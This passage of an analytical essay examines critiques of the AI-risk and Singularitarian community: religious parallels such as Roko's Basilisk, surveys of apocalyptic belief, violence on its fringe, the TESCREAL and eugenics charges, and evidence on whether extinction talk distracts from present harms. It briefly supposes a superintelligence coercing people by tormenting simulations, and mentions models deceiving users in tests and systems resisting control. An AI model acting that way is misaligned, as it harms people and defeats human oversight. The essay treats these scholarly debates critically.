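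Between 2000 and 2024, the community kept its belief that superintelligence would transform everything but reversed its attitude to politics, so the belief does not automatically lead to contempt for politics. That contempt could have come from the Extropians' libertarianism, or from the fact that no government would have listened. A critic can still say that the belief delayed the change, because people who thought they could build a friendly superintelligence themselves saw little need to persuade anyone else.

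### Hope, despair and the basilisk

The anthropologist Beth Singler observed two groups and contrasted the "existential hope" of a transhumanist conference in Britain with the "existential despair" she found on LessWrong. She argued that both grow out of anxiety about the world as it is.

The two-day conference took place during the 2016 match in which a computer program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. About 60 people attended, most of them young men studying philosophy or technical subjects. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering by changing the biology of mood so that people would be happier from birth. Others talked about leaving Earth in bodies that might no longer be recognisably human. Singler told the group that its search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded like talk of a god, which the members strongly denied.

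Her stranger example comes from LessWrong, where a user called Roko argued in 2010 that a benevolent superintelligence would want to have existed as early as possible, because more people die with every day of delay. It would therefore have a reason to make people in the past help build it, and might do so by tormenting simulated copies of those who had known it was possible but had not helped. On this argument, merely hearing the idea puts a person in danger, so readers named it Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it.

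The argument's obvious flaw is that the AI seems to have nothing to gain by carrying out the threat, since tormenting people after it exists cannot make it arrive any sooner. Roko relied on unusual theories of rational choice, popular on the site, in which an agent can sometimes have reason to carry out such threats anyway. Yudkowsky banned the topic, which made the argument famous. He hoped the argument was false, but said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

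Some users recognised the resemblance to religion at once. They said they had heard much the same thing in Sunday school, and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case hell is real. A group made up mostly of atheists had produced its own doctrine of eternal punishment, which is hard to explain if religious patterns do not influence its members. But one frightening post does not show how many people believed it. Some outsiders accused the community of using the basilisk to raise money for AI research, though a community trying to frighten donors would probably not have suppressed the threat.

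Singler chose her two examples because they illustrate hope and despair clearly, so they cannot show how common either is. Anxiety about AI also exists outside LessWrong. Singler collected ordinary Twitter users' responses to a video of a robot jumping over obstacles, which included expressions of fear and many jokes about the film *The Terminator*.

### What a resemblance can show

Singularitarians have objected to the comparison with religion from the start. Yudkowsky insisted in 2000 that the Singularity would have natural causes, that its outcome was uncertain, and that it depended on human choices. A later defence on Wikipedia, which Hughes quoted in 2012, added that insiders would get no special privileges and unbelievers would face no revenge.

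These differences are real, but not all of them apply to every Singularitarian. Moravec expected people who changed early to have a much better chance than those who waited, and the basilisk punishes people for failing to help. Others accept the comparison with religion. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil included a joke photograph of himself as a street prophet and called freeing human thought from biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking". The futurist John Smart has compared his forecast of a worldwide mind with the theology of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected humanity to converge on a final union with God.

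Some scholars think the word "religion" fits even the movement's secular members. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) use the psychologist William James's definition of religion as people's experiences of whatever they consider divine. James thought mystical experiences are brief and hard to put into words, seem to reveal a deep truth, and come over a person without effort. Horváth and Lovász look for similar experiences among transhumanists, and ask whether even meeting by video could be an early form of ritual. A definition broad enough to include video meetings would also include many ordinary work meetings. James also judged religious experiences by their results and not their origins, so on his view calling transhumanism a religion would not be a criticism.

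Neither a belief's origin nor its resemblance to religion shows that it is false. Comparisons with the Book of Revelation cannot settle whether an AI would resist correction, because that depends on how engineers build and train it.

Past failed predictions are somewhat more informative. An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares fear of AI with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people have expected the apocalypse. The list shows that people often predict the end of the world without good reason, so a sincere prediction is weak evidence on its own. But the list could only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Most of the people who made these predictions also relied on scripture or visions, so we can learn little from their failures about people who make a different kind of argument.

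Hughes thought apocalyptic fear had helped to get the year 2000 computer bug fixed. In the late 1990s programmers realised that many old computer systems stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Some Christians took this as a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. As Hughes's chapter notes, many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, though others dispute whether they were worth the cost.

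Hughes gave bioterrorism as an example of fear doing harm. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government concentrated more on engineered weapons than on natural diseases such as pandemic flu, which he considered more likely and more deadly. This objection depends on comparing the two risks, whether or not the fear resembles religion, and someone would have to make the same kind of comparison to show that Ord overrates the risk from AI.

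The resemblance may still help explain who finds the arguments convincing. A person who already knows a story in which the world ends and a chosen few save it may find the case for AI risk easier to follow, and may stop looking for objections sooner. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 84% of respondents had no religious views, but only 30% came from families without religion. So most respondents had left a religion, and some may have missed having one. But most Americans also grow up with some religion, so these figures do not show that former believers are especially likely to join.

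If the story does attract people in this way, outsiders should give more weight to those who came to fear AI without any interest in the Singularity.

### Apocalyptic belief in the general public

Psychologists have recently measured the effects of such beliefs. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied over 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, with 2,079 in six pilot studies and 1,409 American adults in a main study. They registered the main study's hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting its data. The main sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of these respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime.

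Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. The new questionnaire measures five things:

- how soon people expect the end
- how far they think humans will cause it
- how far they think God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much control they feel they have over it
- whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad

Each participant then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Each group had about 280 people. Unregulated AI was one of the technological examples. Participants rated how serious the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

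The UBC Psychology news release *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. Those who thought God controlled the end were less willing to support prevention. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that these patterns remained when the researchers allowed for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies.

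The survey did not study Singularitarians, but its results count against the assumption that anyone who expects the end of the world will wait passively for it. People who fear extinction by AI think that humans would cause it, and many think it could come soon. If they resemble the people in the survey, we would expect them to want strong action, as MIRI and PauseAI do.

The willingness to accept martial law also gives some support to Hughes's worry that people with apocalyptic beliefs may favour authoritarian solutions. The study cannot show that the beliefs cause this willingness, because the researchers only observed which attitudes went together. It also cannot show that a strong response is excessive, since that depends on how large the danger is.

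People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported more extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that people can cope with threats that distress others if they believe that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. That could describe the young Yudkowsky, who took the dangers seriously but expected to help bring about a world without death. It fits his later views much less well, since he now expects extinction.

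Apocalyptic belief is also too common to explain much about this community by itself. If nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, a critic still has to explain why only a few thousand people decided to work on AI.

### Violence

In 2012 Hughes asked why people who thought computer scientists might destroy humanity had done little more than give a few dollars to AI research. He suggested that the men who held this belief had mostly not grown up with guns or served in the military, that they saw the computer as their tool for changing the world, and that they rarely lived near others who agreed with them.

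At the time, the obvious danger came from people who hated technology. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, had killed three people and injured 23 with bombs aimed largely at scientists and others he associated with modern technology. In 2011 anarchists who admired him claimed responsibility for attacks on nanotechnology laboratories and named the Singularity Institute among dozens of targets. Hughes expected transhumanists and Singularitarians to be the targets of further attacks rather than the attackers.

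Since then, a small group called the Zizians has emerged from the edges of the Bay Area rationalist community. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes it as cultlike and linked to six deaths. Its alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, faces a federal gun charge. One of the dead was David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent killed after he stopped a car in Vermont in January 2025. The driver could face the death penalty if convicted, but the case was still pretrial in September, according to *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026).

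The Zizians had taken ideas about AI and rational choice from the rationalists, combined them with militant veganism and their own theories of the mind, and become bitter opponents of the community's main organisations. A shooting at a traffic stop does not look like an attempt to bring about or prevent the Singularity. The case is better evidence that a small, isolated group can turn almost any demanding ideas into a reason to distrust everyone else.

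Fear or hatred of AI played a clearer part in an attack in San Francisco. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a man the same day (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). The suspect was 20 years old. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that authorities attributed the attack to hatred of AI. Somebody fired a gun at the house two days later, but the authorities' statement about motive concerned only the first attack.

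The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all other violence, and said he had posted 34 messages in that time. Fortune (2026) reported that none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both said he had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

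These cases show that Hughes's explanation for the lack of violence was incomplete. The Zizians had guns and lived together, but many peaceful rationalists also share houses, so living near people who agree does not usually lead to violence. Most members may have refrained from violence because they think murder is wrong and expect it to damage their cause. Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre is also alarming, but it concerns states enforcing an international agreement, not attacks by private citizens.

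A few cases are very little evidence about thousands of people. The United States has had roughly five to seven homicides a year per 100,000 residents in recent years. At that rate, a group of 10,000 people would account for about six in a decade. A community of educated people with technical jobs should have a much lower rate, but the deaths associated with the Zizians all involve one small circle, so they are closer to a single event than to six independent ones. Nobody knows exactly how many people belong to the wider community. These numbers can't settle whether its beliefs make violence more likely.

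The question still matters for prevention, because one attacker can do great harm even if nearly everyone else is peaceful. Agustín Covarrubias, a director of Kairos, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks. But he thought it was time to work out how to stop people from developing extremist ideas inspired by its debates. In 2008, Hughes had said he expected violence whenever believers gave particular scientists or companies a special role in the end of the world, and had recommended regulating whole fields of technology instead of singling out individuals.

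## The charge of eugenic ancestry and elite interest

Other critics trace belief in the Singularity to eugenics, the movement to improve the human race by influencing who has children. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, made this case with Torres in "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, April 2024). They argue that eugenic ideas about intelligence lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also think that talk of saving humanity serves the interests of the billionaires who pay for it.

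### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

The acronym TESCREAL began as a convenience. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, Torres recalled that they could hardly mention anyone in their draft without listing several movements. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone". Cosmism here mostly means the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's version, which wants posthuman minds to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

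Gebru and Torres start their argument with the eugenicists of early twentieth-century Britain and America, who wanted society to have more people with desirable traits such as intelligence. Some of these eugenicists later proposed that humanity should surpass itself altogether, an idea that became transhumanism. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share members with it, and they keep its high regard for intelligence. People who hold these ideologies founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru and Torres conclude that the wish to build AGI has eugenic roots, and that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive among the people building it. They also object, on engineering grounds that do not depend on this history, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

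Their case combines historical, sociological and moral claims, any of which could be proved without the others. Letters and publications can show whether transhumanists got their ideas from eugenicists. To show that the seven ideologies form one movement, and that this movement drives the race to build AGI, a critic needs to know how many people hold several of them and whether companies would have pursued AGI without it. To support the moral claim, the critic also needs an account of what was wrong with eugenics and evidence that the same wrong is happening again.

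### Julian Huxley and a present-day AI safety researcher

The British biologist Julian Huxley is the clearest link between eugenics and transhumanism. Genetic Literacy Project's *Revisiting first UNESCO director Julian Huxley’s embrace of eugenics* suggests that he became interested in eugenics through an Oxford tutor who wrote about improving humanity and a friend, Alexander Carr-Saunders, who wrote books on eugenics. Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, though Seen & Unseen dates his first use of it to 1951. According to Globaia, which has published a digest of the TESCREAL paper, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning its genetic quality was declining, and called for new techniques of human reproduction.

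Huxley therefore held both ideas at the same time. Anyone who says that transhumanism has nothing to do with eugenics is wrong.

Some researchers today test whether language models deceive their users. Huxley's eugenics shaped their priorities only if the transhumanists of the 1980s took something from him, they passed it on to the people who first worried about AI, and the researchers' own reasons still depend on it. Later transhumanists, including Bostrom, have named Huxley as a forerunner, which is some evidence that the transhumanists of the 1980s drew on him. However, movements often adopt ancestors after the fact, and Huxley had been dead for thirteen years when the first issue of *Extropy* came out. There is less evidence that his ideas reached the people who first worried about AI, since Good's 1965 argument that machines could design better machines does not mention breeding or inherited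 talent. If a researcher took up the work because she saw a model give deceptive answers in a test, her reasons don't depend on Huxley.

The paper does not accuse her of being a eugenicist. According to Globaia's digest, many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. But if she can do the work without knowing or needing the ideology, its history doesn't show that she has chosen the wrong problem.

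Other fields also have eugenic ancestry. Sear (2021), in *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, writes that demographers were heavily involved in eugenics in the early twentieth century and largely rejected it after the Second World War. Sear thinks eugenic ideas are now returning to academic discussion and wants demographers to resist them. This criticism concerns what some academics argue today, and it would hold even if demography had no eugenic past. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which researchers now use to find racial bias in algorithms.

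### Coercion and choice

Whether transhumanism is a form of eugenics depends partly on what "eugenics" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) points out that the word literally means "good birth", which most parents want, but that its history includes forced sterilisation and the Nazi death camps. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people whom officials considered "feeble minded", and did not repeal its sterilisation law until 1979.

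Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics by their methods. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Since the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies have offered ways to change individuals directly, and Torres counts transhumanism as part of this second wave. Its defenders sometimes call it "liberal eugenics" because individuals would choose for themselves.

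Hughes replies that most transhumanists defend reproductive freedom and so oppose the state control that made eugenics terrible. This fits his own polls, in which almost every WTA member who answered treated enhancement as a personal right. A LessWrong post, *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, similarly describes the history of eugenics as a disaster and explores ways to allow genetic choices about children without repeating it.

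Freedom of choice is a large difference, but it does not answer every objection. Some eugenicists also preferred persuasion to force, and many people find them repellent because they ranked human beings by worth. Torres also thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. For example, insurers or schools might penalise the children of parents who refused to select their embryos. These are good reasons to be careful about genetic selection, but they have little bearing on the risk of extinction by AI. Someone can oppose every kind of genetic enhancement and still think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

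### The value placed on intelligence

The evidence about the community's own members is more damaging than the evidence about its ancestry. Globaia reports that the paper cites 1996 messages from the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of them and apologised for it in 2023. Other members worried at the time that the press would call transhumanists racists or neo-Nazis. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which discussed genetic explanations for racial differences in IQ.

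The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested scoring people by their expected value to the movement. According to Carla Zoe Cremer, a former member, a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. The scheme scored people who worked on AI highest and people who worked on poverty or climate change low. The test comes closer than Huxley's career to showing an effect on priorities, because such a score could influence whom the movement cultivates. It would be stronger evidence if the centre had then used the scores, or if people with low scores had wanted to work on different problems.

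Gebru and Torres also point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer cope. This is an old eugenic idea, and it is fair to ask why he included it. But Bostrom did not make it a priority. He added that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, and that human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments make the question irrelevant.

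People who fear AI also treat intelligence as a kind of power, whereas the eugenicists treated it as a measure of a person's worth. The case for AI risk depends on separating intelligence from worth, because a very intelligent machine could have worthless or terrible goals. The young Yudkowsky was closer to the eugenicists' attitude, but he was then hurrying to build a superintelligence, and he put safety first only after he stopped believing that intelligence guarantees goodness. Reverence for intelligence may therefore help explain why some people want to build AGI, but it poorly explains why others want to stop them.

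### One movement or several

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres recognises that people in the bundle disagree about AI, and divides them into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and doomers, who think it probably will. In Torres's account, both groups want the same future of digital minds, space settlement and immortality, and differ mainly on how likely extinction is. Gebru calls their visions of utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin.

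The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to stop AI research, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and equality before the law. An outsider new to these assumptions may find the acronym TESCREAL useful.

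Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of all its participants. An effective altruist may worry about AI but reject transhumanism. The surveys of members support this, since many transhumanists did not favour Singularitarianism and effective altruists tend to doubt that most of the future's value lies in digital minds.

A history of famous members can hide such differences. Suppose that 20 prominent people each belong to five of the seven movements, and 5,000 others each belong to one. The biographies of the 20 would suggest a single movement, although 99.6% of members belong to only one of the seven. But leaders have more influence than ordinary members, so the overlap still matters when asking who founded the companies.

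Brennan also defends the members against the charge that their thought experiments make them dangerous. Moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and hardly anyone acts on the strangest conclusions. According to Brennan, rationalists and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become too extreme. They admit they have no principled way to decide where to stop. Brennan adds that they expect powerful AI fairly soon, so they are not devoting their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance.

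In Brennan's view, the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", which goes too far, because a person's view of future generations can determine whether a very small risk deserves priority. But Brennan is right that nobody can learn how large the risk is by tracing the ancestry of ideologies.

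People within the bundle also disagree on practical questions. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The TESCREAL paper urges researchers not to build AGI. On what AI companies should do next, the people who coined the acronym are closer to Yudkowsky than he is to Andreessen. Brennan criticises Torres for condemning Yudkowsky's willingness to enforce a ban by military force but not explaining how else to enforce a moratorium.

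Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, go further than Brennan. In a 2023 essay, they compare the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory, because it connects billionaires, universities and charities through a shared ideology and treats the connections as proof of a common purpose. They think the attack overlooks the progressive wing of each movement and discourages the left from thinking about the future at all. They agree with some of the criticisms, especially those of the rich. They were still discussing what is wrong with the acronym in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

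The paper relies on public donations, published manifestos and people who attend the same conferences. None of that requires a secret plan, so "conspiracy" is too strong a word for it. But the argument resembles a conspiracy theory when it explains away evidence against it. According to People of Color in Tech (2023), Gebru announced that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had fully aligned himself with the bundle after he wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. In the Truthdig conversation, she said that he had not been part of it before. If concluding that AI might kill everyone makes a scientist part of the bundle, then by definition only people in the bundle believe this, and no independent scientist can confirm the danger.

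*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own attacks on millennialism to religious and ideological polemics of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if this is correct, ancestry doesn't make the critics' arguments, or the ideas they criticise, any more or less sound.

### Effective altruism as a "Trojan horse"

A year before the TESCREAL paper came out, Gleiberman (2023) made the more specific accusation, in a University of Antwerp working paper titled *Effective Altruism*, that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders used an uncontroversial cause, saving lives in poor countries, to lead people towards a much more radical one.

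The Extropians had a bad reputation, and in 2002 Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their elitist anarcho-capitalism, support government action to make new technologies safe, and insist on fair access to them. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists then presented their aims as humanitarian aid. Some promised to save lives. The Singularity Institute told donors in 2002 that it knew of no more effective way to help people than bringing about the Singularity, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, argued that it would save more lives than feeding the hungry. Others, above all Bostrom, emphasised the danger that new technologies could destroy humanity. Effective altruists later adopted this second approach and called it longtermism.

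Gleiberman describes warnings that AI could kill everyone as a way to promote the technology through "inoculation", in which advocates admit the faults of their project before critics can raise them. The warnings make advocates seem responsible and encourage people to assume that AI is coming and that the only choice is between a good version and a bad one. Gleiberman compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles, which led the United States to build more of its own.

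Some facts support the accusation. Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, co-wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006 that defended human enhancement. The movement's main funder has paid for research on ageing and on mapping the brain. But the Trojan horse charge implies that people hid their real aim, and Gleiberman's evidence mostly shows that the movement's leaders knew transhumanists and came to share some of their goals. Hughes published his advice openly, addressed it to transhumanists, and later attacked the Singularity Institute for thinking it could save the world.

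Karnofsky's record is also hard to reconcile with the alleged plot. He co-founded GiveWell, whose recommended charities were the movement's public face, and in 2012 he published a long argument against giving to the institute whose aims the movement was supposedly hiding. Effective altruists still rate global health about as highly as AI risk. A gradual change of mind explains these facts at least as well as deliberate concealment does. Private letters from the founders could settle the question if they showed that AI had been their main aim from the start.

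Gleiberman also wrote in 2023 that effective altruists consider it wrong to halt the development of superintelligence. The supporting quotations include one from Nate Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to extinction. In 2025 Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called for a worldwide halt. He can consistently believe that a permanent ban would be a tragedy and that a ban is necessary now, but he is no longer promoting the laboratories' product if he is asking governments to close them.

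The idea that warnings about AI can speed up its development is more convincing, and it does not require a hidden motive. Gebru described the pattern in the Truthdig conversation. Billionaires who worried about AI funded DeepMind, Google bought it, and other worried people founded OpenAI so that Google would not control the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided that it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Each group had a safety reason for starting another company, and the race sped up. This is a serious objection to building AI in order to make it safe, but it gives no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

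### Becker on technological salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, makes a broader case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that treats every problem as technological, promises an escape from human limits, and is profitable for the technology industry. He thinks that superintelligence and cities on Mars are fantasies, that most of humanity's greatest problems are social, and that very high taxes on billionaires would do more good. He calls the thinkers whom billionaires support "kept futurists".

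In a hostile review, *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He says nobody can consistently claim that superintelligence is impossible and also demand strict regulation to stop companies from building it. Becker could easily reply that a government might regulate a company trying to build a perpetual motion machine if the attempt wasted huge amounts of electricity and exploited its workers. But his case for regulation then depends on harms that can occur without superintelligence, because he cannot cite the danger of something he considers impossible.

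Ćirković also rejects the division between social and technological problems. He uses the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology, "the active human interface with the material world", to argue that Becker's social solutions are technological too. This is mostly a dispute about words. Even if a tax law counts as technology, people still have to decide whether to put their effort into tax laws or AI laboratories.

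Ćirković is more persuasive about money. Becker says a foundation grant supported his book, and Ćirković points out that the foundation's money also came from a rich man. If patronage discredits Bostrom, it should discredit Becker too. It would be better to check both men's claims more carefully where they suit their funders.

Ćirković is not neutral either, since he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, but he does not share Yudkowsky's fears. In the same review he defends transhumanism and the study of existential risks, and calls the idea that AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense". He fits several of the seven ideologies but rejects the belief that is supposed to follow from them.

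### Whether donors' interests predict the priorities

Gebru thinks longtermism appeals to billionaires because it does not require them to give up their wealth. In her view, it lets them believe that their intelligence and money could save humanity, which makes complaints about how they treat their workers seem small. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which describes the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, records a related suggestion that the rich worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would also affect them.

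These explanations fit some people better than others. Well-paid effective altruists also give to malaria charities, although malaria doesn't threaten them. The profits of AI companies cannot explain how the fear began, because Yudkowsky changed his mind in about 2002, when nobody was making a fortune from general AI, and his institute was still tiny in 2009. Donors' interests could more plausibly explain why the idea spread after 2015, when rich people with stakes in AI began to pay for research on its risks.

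If those stakes determined the priorities, the people who received the money would avoid threatening the industry's profits. Andreessen's views are easy to predict from his financial interests, since he invests in technology companies and wants AI to develop faster. According to Truthdig, he put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. MIRI's position is harder to explain this way, because two of its most important early donors, Thiel and Tallinn, both invested in AI companies, yet MIRI now wants governments to shut down the most advanced AI development everywhere.

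*Whose Safety?* (2026), which restates Gebru and Torres's argument from the perspective of Black studies, treats calls to stop as temporary and says the fear of apocalypse drives people to build AGI first. Elon Musk is the best example. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. (Gebru said he announced it the day after he signed.) She thinks he warns of an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. That may be true of Musk, but MIRI has no AI product to sell and has asked for far more than six months.

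A critic can reply that demanding a worldwide halt does investors no harm as long as no government accepts it. Donors may also follow their interests less visibly, by choosing which safety work to fund. Methods that make an AI system follow instructions more reliably also make it easier to sell. Gleiberman gives the example of Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who received safety funding and then co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. An investor in AI would therefore have reason to prefer technical research to a ban, but so would a donor with no investments who thought the research was likely to succeed.

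Comparing donors with different financial interests helps separate these explanations. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had received a gift worth $665 million from a cryptocurrency fortune, whose owner had much less to lose from a pause than an AI investor would. This fits the argument from interests. But Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, signed the letter even though he was an early investor in Anthropic.

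## The charge that extinction crowds out present harms and politics

Even if the community's members are sincere and its donors disinterested, their priorities could do harm by displacing better ones. Critics make two claims that people often confuse. One is that fear of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from problems such as biased algorithms, lost jobs, surveillance and climate change. The other is that the community wants a few experts to solve AI risk technically and neglects regulation and redistribution. Either can be true without the other. A campaign for a treaty on superintelligence is political, but it may take up time that legislators would have spent on surveillance. Donors who fund a safety laboratory with money they would otherwise have spent on themselves take nothing from other causes, but they are still relying on a technical solution.

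### Floridi and the later critics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made an early version of the first claim in 2015. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* attributed three "dogmas" to Singularitarians: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that people now alive have a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. Floridi had found these beliefs funny until Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced similar fears. He now called them "irresponsibly distracting" and a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who had forgotten famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters.

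The argument depends heavily on Floridi's other claim, that true AI is "utterly implausible". If he was right, any time spent on superintelligence is wasted, and there is no need to measure how much it takes from other problems. He argued that no one had any idea how to engineer true AI, and promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the top prize in a contest for passing as human by July 2018. No program did. But AI systems now do a substantial amount of AI research, so critics can no longer assume that true AI is implausible and have to show that more valuable work is being neglected.

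Later critics mostly compare extinction with the harm AI already does, rather than with famine. The editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They thought such talk encouraged countries to race and let a few technology executives dominate the debate. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold, unsupported claims but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* echoes Floridi's complaint about the rich world. It questions why wealthy countries should get to rank extinction first, when misinformation had already done damage in places such as Kenya before today's language models existed.

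Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument step by step so that readers could check it. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.) In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy and argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

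Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Such examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while other people worry about extinction, but not what those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there are some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias may spend months cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to stop a system from resisting control.

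### Whether one fear drives out another

The best evidence on public attention comes from three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

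Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Effect of extinction headlines on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
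|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the two researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

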